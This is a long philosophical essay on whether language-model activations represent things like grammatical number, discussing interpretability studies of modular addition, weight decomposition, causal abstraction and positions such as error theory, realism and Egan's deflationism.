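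Why should it matter whether a network has to predict the whole sentence? Ahuja and colleagues propose that phrase structure is the simplest explanation of all the words together, even if "use the nearest noun" is the simpler explanation of the verb alone. To test this they compared two kinds of grammar, one that builds phrases inside phrases and one that strings words together from left to right, by the usual Bayesian measure:

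P(grammar | data) ∝ P(grammar) × P(data | grammar)

Simpler grammars get a higher P(grammar). Where the networks generalised by phrase structure, the grammar with phrases scored higher. In the one case where the left-to-right grammar scored higher, the networks did not generalise by phrase structure. This is a correlation over a few artificial datasets, from networks with about 18 million parameters, and it may not hold for large models. This sort of explanation still suits an error theorist, because it accounts for a grammatical habit by the training objective and the data, without appealing to a state that stands for a grammatical subject.

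The same experiments also show that the explanation is incomplete. Ahuja and colleagues took a network partway through training, when it got 30% of the new questions right, and switched off selected attention heads. One set of the remaining heads got 100% of the new questions right. Another got 0% of them right but 100% of the familiar kind, as a network following the crude rule would. Both sets persisted as training continued, although the whole network's answers moved towards the grammatical rule. When the researchers added 10,000 examples that fitted only the grammatical rule, the set that followed the crude rule never appeared. Ambiguous data therefore explains why the network contained both sets. But nobody could have learned from the task alone that both were there, because the network's answers reflect only the balance between them.

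### Explaining the recipe

Ku and colleagues turn this kind of work into a general programme. People wrote the training objective, so they understand it better than anything else about a language model. Ku and colleagues propose to start with that objective, work out what an ideal solution would look like, and then explain any departures from it at lower levels. For example, the probability that an event happens and the probability that it doesn't should add up to 1. GPT-4's estimates systematically don't, in a pattern that resembles people's errors. An error theorist can use this method, but Ku and colleagues don't reach the error theorist's conclusion, because they expect to find representations at the algorithmic level.

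Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording came closer to what an error theorist wants in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019). They pointed out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights that may have no short description. They recommended explaining networks by their architecture, objective and learning rule, and thought neuroscientists might do better to study how brains develop and learn than to catalogue what individual neurons respond to. For subject-verb agreement, the explanation would be that this architecture, adjusted in this way to predict English text, ends up putting "are" after plural subjects.

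Lillicrap and Kording didn't claim that the trained states have no content, but if they are right, looking for it may be a poor use of time. However, the same architecture, objective, learning rule and data can produce different networks. Ahuja and colleagues kept all four the same and trained five networks for each task with different random seeds. On English questions, some of the five always followed the grammatical rule and others often did not. The shared factors can explain why the grammatical rule is a likely outcome, but explaining why one network learned it and another did not requires looking at the weights, where the networks differ.

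### Addition with sines and cosines

The clearest explanation of a network from its weights is of one that does a task much simpler than grammar. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer network to add whole numbers modulo 113, which means adding them and keeping the remainder after division by 113, so that 50 + 80 gives 17. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. For a long time it was accurate only on those, and then it became accurate on nearly all the others.

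From the weights, Nanda and colleagues worked out how it did this. The network's first table turns each number n into the cosine and sine of nw, for several angles w. The network mainly uses five angles, w = 360° × k/113, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For k = 14, w is about 44.6°. Leaving out full turns, 50w is then 70.1° and 80w is 328.1°, which gives

cos 50w ≈ 0.34, sin 50w ≈ 0.94

cos 80w ≈ 0.85, sin 80w ≈ −0.53

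The middle of the network multiplies and combines these values:

cos 130w = 0.34 × 0.85 − 0.94 × (−0.53) ≈ 0.79

sin 130w = 0.94 × 0.85 + 0.34 × (−0.53) ≈ 0.62

Both lines are instances of the identities for the cosine and sine of a sum that one learns at school. The final table uses another such identity to give each possible answer c the score

cos 130w × cos cw + sin 130w × sin cw = cos (130 − c)w

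For c = 17 the difference is 113, which is exactly 14 full turns, so the score is 1. The neighbouring answer 18 scores 0.71, but 25 scores 0.998 because eight steps of 44.6° almost make a full turn. The network therefore needs several angles. If all five angles count equally, 17 scores 5 in total and 25 scores about 1.4.

There is good evidence that the network works this way. Formulas of this kind account for 95% of the variation in its output scores. Removing the five frequencies reduces its performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improves it.

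Millière and Buckner describe the algorithm as one of "representing numbers as rotations", but this description seems to add nothing to the identities. If an experimenter replaced the values for 50 with those for 51 at all five frequencies, the network would answer 18. A realist can say that the network misrepresented 50 as 51, while an error theorist can say that cos 51w and sin 51w went into the formula, which then yields 18. Both accounts also predict that if only k = 14 were working, the network would be much more likely to confuse 17 with 25 than with 18. In this case the identities explain the network's behaviour, and talk of representing angles conveniently summarises them.

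An error theorist can welcome this example, but it doesn't show that arithmetic is enough in general. The explanation replaces the network's roughly 225,000 weights, going by its published dimensions, with five frequencies and some trigonometry, rather than listing every multiplication. It also covers systems with quite different parts. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds the same identities at work in a network that generates images. The error theorist therefore still explains the network by a procedure, at a level between the task and the weights, and denies only that the procedure's quantities are about anything.

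This is also why the example doesn't carry over easily to grammar. In trigonometry, a theorem leads from the inputs to the answer, and the intermediate steps already have names, such as "cos 130w", that don't depend on what the steps represent. There is no such theorem for getting from "keys" to "are", so anyone describing the steps in between has to name them, and the obvious name for whatever passes from the noun to the verb is "the grammatical number of the subject".

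### Taking the weights apart

Most attempts to find such intermediate steps in language models look at activations. Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq argued in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025) that this may be a mistake, because methods that search activations for structure are likely to find features that help describe how the activations are distributed but that the network's computation may not use. Some of the structure comes from the text. Suppose recipes contain more plural subjects than obituaries, and a model's activations differ between the two. A direction that separates recipes from obituaries will then be correlated with plural subjects, even if no weight that affects the verb uses that direction.

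The alternative is to divide up the weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, do this for a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They write each table of weights as a sum of very simple pieces. Each piece consists of two vectors, v and u, and turns an activation x into

(v · x) u

Each piece measures how far x extends in the direction v and outputs that much of u. A table can be split into such pieces in endless ways, so the method looks for pieces that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible mattering for any one input. Removing the rest, in any combination, should not disturb the output. An earlier version, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), checked this with random removals. Bushnaq and colleagues use a much harder test, searching for the removals that do the most damage.

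Bushnaq and colleagues found that two pieces in one attention layer together detect "it" followed by a form of "to be". Other pieces help determine whether the model predicts "his" or "her". The researchers also rewrote some weights by hand and changed the model's predictions about emotions in a way they could foresee, which is good evidence that they understood that part of the model.

A piece of this kind is a precise version of the relay that Ramsey had in mind. Suppose that one of them acts on the activation at "keys", and that its output reaches the last activation unchanged. By the formula for the two verbs, it adds

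(v · x) × ((a − s) · u)

to the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of "are" and "is". That is an exact statement of what the piece does, and it doesn't contain the word "plural".

Still, a researcher who found such a piece would want to know when v · x is large, and the answer might be "when the subject is plural". *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes v as what a piece reads from an activation and u as the information it writes for later layers. An error theorist can accept these descriptions as statements about when the piece operates, much as one can say that a thermostat clicks when the room is cold, whereas a realist will take them as statements about representational content. Breaking the weights into pieces doesn't settle which of them is right, but it gives them a much better defined object to disagree about.

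Large networks might also not divide into such pieces at all. Bushnaq and colleagues remark in a footnote that one would first have to accept, as a philosophical matter, that such mechanisms exist in networks larger than toy models. If they don't, an explanation from the arithmetic is just the complete list of weights. That list would be accurate, and it could be used to compute the model's output for any sentence. But the only way to find out from it which sentences the model gets wrong would be to run the model on them, which one could do without an explanation.

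### Different means to the same answers

Explanations from the task have the opposite weakness: they apply equally to every network that gives the same answers. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) shows that this matters even for addition. Some networks use what the paper calls the Clock algorithm, which adds the two angles as in the example above. Others use the Pizza algorithm, which averages the two points on the circle. For 50 and 80 at k = 14, the average is roughly (0.59, 0.21). This point lies at 19.1°, half the Clock's 38.2°, and later steps can compute the answer from its direction. If the two points are almost opposite each other, their average is close to the centre, so this frequency contributes little. Small changes to a network's width or attention strength can switch it from one algorithm to the other.

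Both kinds of network answer 17, and the task explains both answers in the same way. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the two kinds share a single algorithm at a more abstract level. But researchers on either side of that argument had to look inside the networks to make their case.

Two commentaries from 2026 go through Marr's levels and find fault with language models at each, but they criticize them as models of human language processing, so they may only appear to support an error theory. Both respond to Futrell and Mahowald, who think linguists should use language models as model systems, roughly as biologists use mice. Resnik (2026), in *Are Language Models Models?*, answers that the networks have little in common with brains at the implementational level, and that there is little reason to expect them to use the same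 algorithms as people. Similar problems can have different solutions, as when sharks find their prey by sensing electricity and dolphins by echolocation. At the computational level, he thinks, the theory would still have to be connected to processes that a brain could plausibly carry out. Nair and Phillips (2026), in *Across the Levels of Analysis*, concentrate on the probabilities that language models assign to words. These predict fairly well how hard people find a text overall, but they do worse on finer effects, such as how readers handle a sentence that swaps who did what to whom. Nair and Phillips want accounts of the mental steps involved.

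These are criticisms of language models as theories of people, and they imply little about content, as one of Resnik's own examples shows. He imagines two aliens who read nearly everything ever written and become brilliant conversationalists, and he asks why anyone would expect their brains to work like ours. That is a good question, but nobody would conclude from it that the aliens represent nothing. If anything, Nair and Phillips make error theory harder to defend, because they think probabilities alone do not explain how people process sentences, and one could say the same about networks.

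### Whether the task already has content

A realist may object that error theorists reintroduce content when they describe the task, since a network that adds must have inputs that stand for numbers. Error theorists answer that people supply this interpretation, and the addition network shows that this can be literally true.

That network's inputs are 113 switches, which Nanda and colleagues labelled from 0 to 112. Suppose someone reads every label as standing for its double, modulo 113. The sum 50 + 80 = 17 then becomes 100 + 47 = 34, which is also correct modulo 113, and so is every other sum in the training data. The weights and the behaviour are the same on either reading (the frequency with k = 14 becomes k = 7). The experimenters decided whether the switch labelled 50 stands for 50 or for 100, and nothing in the network or its training determines it. A realist can reply that the states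 still represent what all the readings have in common, a position in a cycle of 113 steps, but this content is less specific than "the number 50".

The error theorist can describe a language model's task as a function from strings of characters to probabilities of further strings, and the strings need not mean anything. Explaining subject-verb agreement also requires the fact that English writers put plural verbs after plural subjects. Plural subjects aren't a kind of string, since "the sheep" can be singular or plural. But this fact is about English, and it would be true even if nobody had ever built a language model.

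The answer works as long as the grammatical category only has to describe the text. It is harder to defend when a model chooses the right verb after nouns that were very rare in its training data, since something inside the model must then respond to rare and common plural subjects in the same way. If that something is a relay, "plural subject" describes what switches it on. But sometimes the relay will switch on when the subject is singular, and the model will choose "are". "Plural subject" then no longer correctly describes the cause, so the error theorist has to find another property of the sentence that switched the relay on, while a realist can say that the model represented the subject as plural.

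## The case that representations explain what models do

Suppose a language model prefers "are" after "The key to the cabinets". A realist about representations will say that the model got the verb wrong because a state inside it represented the singular subject as plural. To defend this explanation, the realist has to say what it takes for a state to represent a subject as plural, and what makes the state incorrect when the subject is singular.

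Martínez (2025) writes in *Mental Representation* that cognitive scientists often posit states that stand for other things in order to explain how a person, an animal or an artificial system performs a task. Harding (2023) takes this approach to language models in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. In one of her invented examples, the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it took "waltzes" for a verb. Finding out whether the suggestion is true requires first deciding what it would mean for BERT to represent a word as a verb. Harding allows that all explanations of this kind might be mistaken, and that the only true ones might be at Marr's computational and implementational levels. She calls this view an error theory. She doesn't hold it, and she points out that arguing for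 it also requires an account of representation.

### Harding's three criteria

Harding's criteria apply to a pattern of activations, meaning all the vectors a layer produces over a task's inputs. She doesn't apply them to single vectors because a vector, like a coded message, carries information only relative to some way of decoding it. The pattern represents a property Z, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, if it meets three conditions much like Millière's: it carries information about Z, the system uses this information to perform the task, and a single activation can misrepresent Z.

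Philosophers who disagree about many other things accept something like these conditions. Harding treats them as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than a strict definition.

The information criterion has a standard measure:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Here H(Z) is the uncertainty about the subject's number before one looks at the activation h, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If singular and plural subjects are equally common, H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe's expected loss, which measures how bad its predictions are, cannot be lower than H(Z | h). So if the probe's expected loss is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about number.

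To illustrate the use criterion, Harding considers the sentence "The man with the children ___ at us", where BERT correctly gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". She supposes that probes can decode both the number of each noun and the sentence's grammatical structure. If an experimenter removes the information about number and BERT stops preferring "waves", BERT was probably using that information. But the intervention might also have damaged the information about structure, and BERT might fail because nothing marks "man" as the subject. The experimenter therefore has to leave all other information in the activation intact.

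It is also hard to know whether the information has really gone. Nobody knows how the later layers read number from the activation, so they may still have access to information that a particular probe can no longer find. Harding's solution is to treat every successful probe of a plausible kind as a stand-in for a way in which the later layers could read it. An intervention a reduces the information about number only if

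H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

for each such probe g, which means that all of them become less certain. She suggests that plausible probes are linear and no larger than they need to be, but she regards the full specification as an open problem. Until someone solves it, two experimenters could agree on every measurement and disagree about whether a network uses its information about number.

Under Harding's misrepresentation criterion, a representation is incorrect if later layers, working as usual, process the input as though it had a property that it lacks. Millière and Buckner propose testing for this with repairs like those of Giulianelli and colleagues. If misrepresentation caused a model to wrongly prefer a plural verb, a probe should classify the activation as plural, and shifting the activation to singular should correct the verb. If the probe instead classifies the activation as singular from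 the start, the mistake probably arose later, when the model selected the verb.

### What makes a state wrong

This test assumes that the activation is supposed to represent the subject's number. Millière and Buckner illustrate the problem with the example of a cell in a frog's brain that responds to flies and occasionally to bees. If the cell represents whatever causes it to respond, its content is "fly or bee", and it is never wrong. Similarly, if both plural subjects and some singular ones produce the same activation in a language model, one could say that the activation represents "plural subject or misleading singular subject". The activation would then be accurate even when the model produced the wrong verb.

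The philosopher Nicholas Shea starts from what explains a system's success. He holds that many explanations in cognitive science work because internal states stand in "exploitable relations" to the world and interact in processes that serve some task. The relation may be a correlation, or a correspondence like the one between a map and a city. On Harding's reading of Shea's theory, the system must also perform the task robustly, and selection or learning must have stabilised that performance.

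In a language model, training is the stabilising process. It preserved the weights that produce the activation because they improved the model's predictions. They did so because the activation usually occurs with plural subjects, which English writers follow with plural verbs. When the activation occurred with a singular subject, it made the predictions worse, so those cases don't explain why training preserved the weights. On Shea's account, the content is therefore "plural subject", and the activation is false when it occurs after "The key to the cabinets". Harding notes that the account is harder to apply to tasks a model was never trained to do, such as one that a user explains with a few examples in a prompt. Subject-verb agreement doesn't have this problem, since it is part of predicting the next word.

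Correspondences need the same restriction as correlations, because they are easy to find. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) uses the example of a map of Toronto. The lines on the map correspond to the streets, but if its owner only used it to soak up spilled milk, this correspondence would explain nothing about what the owner did. The map also carries information about which ink the printer had available, but it doesn't represent the ink to someone navigating with it, because nothing they do depends on that information.

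Othello-GPT is the best-known case of a model that exploits a correspondence. Its makers trained the network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "A4, E6, B3", without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Yetman reports that at best 99.99% of its moves were legal, and still 99.98% after the researchers retrained it on games that left out a quarter of the possible lines of play. According to Millière and Buckner, later researchers could read the position of the pieces from the activations with linear probes. When these researchers changed the activations as if one square held a different piece, the model's predicted moves became legal for the altered board. Its success at making legal moves therefore seems to depend on the match between activations and board, as Shea's account requires. Further work suggests that the network uses many local and sometimes conflicting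 rules rather than one consistent procedure. This is messier than a realist might like, but the rules still operate on states that correspond to squares.

Not all realists think that misrepresentation should be a criterion for representation. Yetman requires that a state carry information the system can exploit, that exploiting it enable robust behaviour, and that the state play a causal role in producing that behaviour. He leaves out misrepresentation because accuracy alone does not explain success. A traveller who systematically misreads an accurate map will reliably get lost, and a driver who keeps to the highways will do well with a map of Toronto that is wrong about everything else. These examples show that a representation's accuracy explains nothing until we know how the system uses it, but they don't show that something could be a representation without the possibility of error. The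 driver example can't even be described without saying that the map misrepresents most of Toronto.

### A network that implements a circuit

Harding and Shea both assume that later processing can use a state for some purpose. Making this precise requires a criterion for when a network's arithmetic carries out a procedure, such as comparing two items or looking up whether a subject is singular or plural. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use the theory of causal abstraction to propose one in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*.

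They describe the network and the procedure as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from others, and the simplest intervention replaces a rule with a fixed value. The alignment map, τ, translates the network's states into values of the procedure's variables. Another function, ω, translates interventions on the network into interventions on the procedure. The procedure H is an abstraction of the network L if, for every intervention i that ω can translate,

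τ(Run(L after i)) = Run(H after ω(i))

The answer is the same whether one intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result, or translates the intervention and runs the procedure.

Their main example is a task that psychologists use to study abstract thought. A person or animal sees two pairs of items and has to judge whether the relation within one pair, same or different, also holds within the other. The answer is yes for AA and BB, yes for AB and CD, and no for AB and CC. People and chimpanzees can do this, but pigeons have not shown that they can.

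A small circuit does the task with four inputs, A1 to A4, each 0 or 1. It sets B1 to 1 if A1 equals A2 and to 0 otherwise, and sets B2 the same way from A3 and A4. Its answer, C, is 1 if B1 equals B2 and 0 otherwise.

Geiger and colleagues then give a network that implements the circuit. It has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units and one output. Each unit applies a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers alone. The first hidden layer computes

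h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4), h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)

The second hidden layer computes

k1 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4), k2 = ReLU(h3 + h4 − h1 − h2)

k3 = h1 + h2, k4 = h3 + h4

and the output is

y = ReLU(k1 + k2 − 0.99 k3 − 0.99 k4)

The alignment map assigns the network's answer the value 1 if y is 0, and 0 if y is positive. It assigns B1 the value 1 if h1 equals h2, and B2 the value 1 if h3 equals h4. Nothing in the circuit corresponds to the second hidden layer.

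For the input (1, 1, 0, 1), one pair matches and the other doesn't, so the circuit outputs 0, as does the network. An experimenter can test whether the network computes this output in the same way by using an interchange intervention, which takes the values that some of the network's units have on one input and copies them into its run on another. For an input that begins (1, 0), the units h1 and h2 have the values 1 and 0. The table shows what happens when the experimenter copies these values into the run on (1, 1, 0, 1).

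| | Input (1, 1, 0, 1) | Same input after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Second hidden layer | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Sum before the last ReLU | 0.01 | −1.98 |
| Network's answer | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit | B1 = 1, B2 = 0, C = 0 | B1 = 0, B2 = 0, C = 1 |

The circuit predicts this change, because setting B1 to 0 makes it equal to B2 and the answer becomes 1. After the swap, the network processes two matching inputs as though they differed. Geiger and colleagues likewise say that a wrongly set variable in the circuit misrepresents its pair.

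The values have to come from real inputs. Suppose the experimenter instead sets h1 and h2 to 1 by hand while the other pair matches. Under the alignment map, equal values count as a match, so the circuit's answer should be 1. But the sum before the last ReLU is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, and the network outputs 0. This doesn't count against the match between circuit and network, because x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 cannot both be positive, so no input produces these values. Geiger and colleagues limit this kind of abstraction to values that the network can reach. That is reasonable for a claim about how the network normally works, but the match may fail when an experimenter sets activations to values the network doesn't normally reach.

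Networks that learn from examples are rarely this tidy. Geiger and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers trained a network on the equality task and could not find groups of hidden units that behaved like B1 and B2. After rotating the space of activations, they found directions that did. The network had learned a procedure that psychologists had proposed for the task, although some researchers had argued that neural networks could not generalise in the right way.

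Ramsey demanded that realists show how a state serves as a representation, and he accepted that a state does so if it passes the result of one small computation to another. In the equality network, h1 and h2 hold the result of comparing the first two items, and later layers combine this with the other comparison. Interchange interventions can provide evidence that a network splits up a task this way, which its answers alone cannot.

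### The same method for grammar

In *Keeping it real* (2026), a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald, Millière argues that language models implement algorithms for linguistic tasks. Futrell and Mahowald call grammatical categories such as "subject" real patterns, a term from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, meaning that describing a model in terms of subjects summarises and predicts its behaviour far more concisely than describing its individual activations would. Millière agrees but thinks this claim is too weak, since many stable statistical regularities are real patterns in this sense. Linguists have traditionally made stronger claims, about the steps by which speakers build and transform grammatical structures.

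Millière also distinguishes algorithms from circuits. Researchers on neural networks use "circuit" to mean a part of a network that causes some behaviour. A description of how a circuit's components interact that leaves out some details is a sketch of a mechanism, and an algorithm is more abstract than such a sketch.

Millière proposes testing for an algorithm by causal abstraction, with variables such as the subject's number, the attractor's number and the form of the verb. An experimenter could run a model on "The keys to the cabinet" and copy in the part of the activation that supposedly holds the subject's number from a run on "The key to the cabinet". If the model uses the subject's number to choose the verb, it should now prefer "is". Copying the number of the attractor, "cabinets", from a run on "The keys to the cabinets" should make no difference. If the model instead uses the number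 of the nearest noun, only copying the attractor's number should change its choice of verb. Erasing information about number impairs agreement, as Millière and Buckner report, but this alone would not show which procedure a model follows.

As evidence, Millière looks for a simple alignment that predicts the verb across many sentences and many places in the network. He thinks that if language models converge on the algorithms linguists have proposed, this supports those algorithms as good solutions to a hard problem, and that if they don't, linguists may have reason to reconsider how people solve it.

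The commentary presents no new experiments, so its claim about present models depends on other people's results. It also moves from algorithms to representations by definition, because Millière takes an algorithm to be a sequence of "representational states and computations". An error theorist who already accepts that a procedure can lack content, as in the addition network, could agree with Millière about which steps a model goes through and still deny that they involve representations.

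### Why representation goes with generalisation

Almost any network counts as implementing almost any algorithm if the alignment map is complicated enough. Geiger and colleagues therefore distinguish implementing an algorithm from behaving in a way that the algorithm explains well.

They illustrate this with a second circuit, which computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. It also compares A1 with A2 but doesn't use the result. This circuit can be mathematically translated into the original one, and vice versa, because B2 can be recovered by checking whether the unused comparison equals the final answer. But to imitate setting B1 to 1, an experimenter would have to rewire the part that computes the answer so that it depended only on A3 and A4. If a child solved the task the way this circuit does, it would be strange to explain her success by saying that she represented the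 first two items as the same and used that representation.

Geiger and colleagues think that such intuitions come from what we want explanations for. If someone cared only about one network's answers to a fixed list of inputs, any alignment that predicted the effects of interventions would be enough. In practice, researchers see a small sample of what a system does, often can't say exactly what the task includes, and want to know what the system will do on new inputs or after more training. An explanation is then more useful if it predicts untested cases.

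Suppose a child can do the equality task with shapes and faces, and can tell an arrow pointing up from one pointing down. If she uses the original circuit, she should be able to do the task with arrows too, since she only has to apply the same comparison to a new kind of item. If she fails, we would conclude that her internal state represented sameness only within some narrower range, if at all. Language models provide similar evidence. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, who used only linear alignment maps and found that locating a model's causal variables helped to predict its behaviour on variations of a task. For example, if the task is to say whether a price lies between two numbers, a variation could give the price in Turkish lira.

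By this standard, a researcher who calls an activation a representation of a plural subject commits to predictions. If experimenters identify the activation with sentences about keys and cabinets, it should also control the verb's form when the nouns are rare or when more words separate the subject from the verb.

Generalisation also matters to whether a state can be wrong. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that follows the circuit perfectly except that it treats one mismatched pair as a match. We would naturally say that the network misrepresents this pair, but a slightly different circuit, with the exception built in, describes the network perfectly and implies no mistake. So a realist has to prefer the simpler circuit even though it is less accurate. Geiger and colleagues suggest two reasons to prefer it. Simpler algorithms may tend to predict better, and a larger system that contains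 the network may correct the odd answer, so that the network tends towards the simpler circuit over time.

Some mistakes aren't misrepresentations on either description. The equality network accepts any numbers as inputs and usually gives the same answer as the circuit. For (3, 7, 5, 6), both pairs differ and the network answers 1. For (0, 200, 0, 1), both pairs also differ, but the sum before the last ReLU is 199 − 198.99 = 0.01, so the network answers 0. The first hidden layer has correctly registered two mismatches, but the later layers have combined them incorrectly. A realist can therefore say where in the network the error arose and check that claim with an interchange intervention. Swapping in the hidden values from a pair that differs by 2 rather than 200 would correct the answer without changing what the hidden pair represents.

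### A causal role without content

Error theorists first reply that all of this describes only a causal role. Information is a correlation between an activation and plural subjects, and use is the activation's effect on the verb. Even the test for misrepresentation consists of a probe's reading, a shift in the activation and a change in the output. A relay of the kind Ramsey describes could produce all these results without being about anything.

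Several people who take representation seriously accept part of this. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, make a similar point about whether models monitor their own states, observing that one state can vary with another without being about it. Yetman agrees with Ramsey that the word "representation" is empty if it covers every causal intermediary. Geiger and colleagues assume that a system's inputs and outputs have content, and ask only how the states in between could come to share it. They conclude that representations understood purely through their causal role will not be enough for predicting new behaviour.

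Wu requires a system to be sensitive to what its states are about. This is stricter than Harding's criteria, because sensitivity to a state's position in activation space isn't enough to satisfy it. It is hard to see what experiment could show that a network meets this requirement, since the later layers receive only the numbers that make up that position. But neurons also receive only signals from other neurons. Unless Wu's requirement allows content to make a difference through physical properties like these, it will rule out representation in brains as well, which most error theorists about language models don't intend.

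Realists can answer that a causal role explains why the model produced "are", but not why "are" was the right choice. That depends on how the activation relates to the subject, and on Shea's account this relation fixes the content. The error theorist can also mention the activation's correlation with plural subjects. But if the description adds that the model succeeds because of this correlation, that training preserved the activation for this reason, and that the activation is an error when it occurs with a singular subject, it contains everything Shea means by content. Coelho Mollo argues that computation can be defined without content and then used to help explain representation. A realist who agrees can accept a content-free account of the algorithm as a first step.

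This answer is good but incomplete, because something can have a function, and fail at it, without representing anything. A heart has the function of pumping blood and sometimes fails, but heartbeats aren't about anything. One can reply that the activation performs its function only by varying with something else, the subject's number, and that it can fail when nothing inside the network has broken. But the same is true of the Venus flytrap, whose mechanism evolved because insects set it off and which may close on something inedible. Realists must either accept that the flytrap represents insects or say what language models have that it lacks.

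Yetman thinks the addition is robust behaviour that would have no unified explanation without representations. He borrows Shea's example of a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder under many different conditions. An account of its muscles and nerves would differ each time, but its representations of the feeder and the surrounding space explain all the cases. For language models, he thinks the only serious alternative to representation is that they retrieve memorised answers from an enormous table. The results from Othello-GPT are strong evidence against such a table but much weaker evidence against relays, which respond to new inputs as readily as old ones.

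Yetman also considers a looser kind of table that groups similar inputs. A translation program using such a table might turn "kitty" into *chaton*, the French for "kitten", because the two English words share several pairs of letters. He replies that the groups are plausibly learned representations of features of the input. Ramsey would presumably call them relays, and the example doesn't show that he would be wrong.

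A better reason to explain behaviour by content is that the same state may have many different effects. Yetman criticises Harding for tying representation to a particular task, since a map of Toronto helps to explain journeys between any two points in the city. Grammatical number also affects more than the verb. After "The keys", a writer uses "they" and "themselves" as well as "are". If one activation controls all of these, the error theorist can describe it as a relay with several outputs, but must then explain why it has these outputs and not others. The realist can answer that each is appropriate if the subject is plural, and can use this common feature to predict effects on untested words. A list of known outputs provides no basis for such predictions. If shifting the activation changed "are" to "is" but never changed "they" to "it", there would be fewer effects to unify, and a relay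 for verbs would be the better description.

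## Positions between error theory and realism

Someone who doubts that the content of an activation explains anything can still say that the activation represents a plural subject. Several philosophers keep such statements but claim much less for them than realists do. Frances Egan treats content as a gloss that the theory itself doesn't need. Fictionalists hold that statements about content are false but worth making. Followers of Daniel Dennett hold that such statements are true if they capture a pattern that makes behaviour easier to predict, even when no single mechanism corresponds to the pattern.

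### Content as a gloss

In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan summarises her deflationary view in three claims about mental and neural states. Calling a state a representation does not presuppose a special relation between the state and what it is about. The same kind of state could have had a different content, or none. People always attribute content for some purpose, to describe features of the mind that are not themselves about anything. In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, she explains that she is nevertheless a realist about vehicles.

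Egan's simplest example is a physical system that adds. A theorist maps the system's states to numbers so that the states for two numbers always lead to the state for their sum. The mapping is a compact description of the system's causal organisation, and Egan calls the numbers the states' mathematical content. She sees little point in asking whether the states *really* represent those numbers, because the mapping is justified if it describes that organisation correctly. A full theory also includes what she calls an ecological component, the general facts about the system's normal environment that explain why computing this function is enough for success there.

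Her view is easy to apply to agreement. Let h be the activation at "keys" and d the direction along which number seems to vary. Suppose h · d is 3 when the subject is plural and −3 when it is singular, and later layers add 0.5 × (h · d) to the log odds of "are" against "is". Then, other things being equal, those odds are about twenty times as high with a plural subject as with a singular one. The ecological component is that in English text positive values usually occur with plural subjects, and writers follow plural subjects with plural verbs. Together these facts explain why the model usually gets the verb right, and on her view "the activation represents a plural subject" is an informal summary of them.

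On this view, the gloss is useful partly because it lets a theorist sort the network's runs into accurate ones and mistakes. If h · d is 3 after "The key to the cabinets", the arithmetic merely makes "are" more likely, and only someone who reads the value as "plural" can call the value wrong. Egan adds in *Reply to Matthen* that a theory has to "double back" and show that it has answered the questions people raised in commonsense terms. For example, people who ask why a model chose the wrong verb are asking about subjects and verbs rather than vectors.

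Egan denies that content belongs to the explanation. She also denies that a state has one correct content regardless of the theorist's purposes. The brain state that leads a frog to snap at flies correlates with flies, frog food and small dark moving things. Egan would let a biologist choose "fly" when explaining the frog's ecological niche, "food" when explaining its survival, and "small dark moving thing" when explaining how the mechanism works.

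In *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, Orlandi (2026) finds this argument from indeterminacy unpersuasive. Our inability to say exactly what a toad's neurons represent doesn't show that they represent nothing, or that their content depends on our interests. Some attributions of content are better than others because of how the mechanism works and the system and environment it works in. Orlandi compares this to a barometer, which can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge depending on what it measures and where. The comparison only partly helps the realist, because people decide which way to use the barometer. A realist about neural networks needs training, rather than people's decisions, to determine what a network represents, as it can on Shea's theory.

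Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, think that Egan's realism about vehicles fits badly with her pragmatism about content. Directions like d illustrate their concern, because researchers find them with probes trained on labelled sentences and so use the supposed content to pick out the vehicle. Egan answers in *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies* that a content attribution can help someone discover a vehicle without becoming part of the theory. She is partly right, since d is a list of numbers, and shifting an activation along it has the same effect however researchers found it. However, the labels explain why anyone would single out d from countless other directions. Egan accepts that theorists describe what they want to explain in terms of content, but denies that the explanation must be in those terms too.

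### Useful falsehoods

Fictionalists agree with error theorists that claims about representation are false, but deny that researchers should therefore stop making them. Mark Sprevak set out the position for neuroscience in *Fictionalism about neural representations* (2013), although he went on to raise objections to it. Orlandi compares it to describing subatomic particles as tiny planets. A physicist can teach and reason with this picture without believing it. Similarly, a fictionalist about language models would say that no activation represents a plural subject, but that pretending one does helps researchers remember results and think of experiments.

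According to Orlandi, Egan rejects fictionalism because the vehicles and the computations they take part in are real. This isn't a strong objection by itself, since a fictionalist can agree that the activations are real. Egan and the fictionalist disagree about whether someone who says that an activation "represents a plural subject" is claiming more than Egan thinks.

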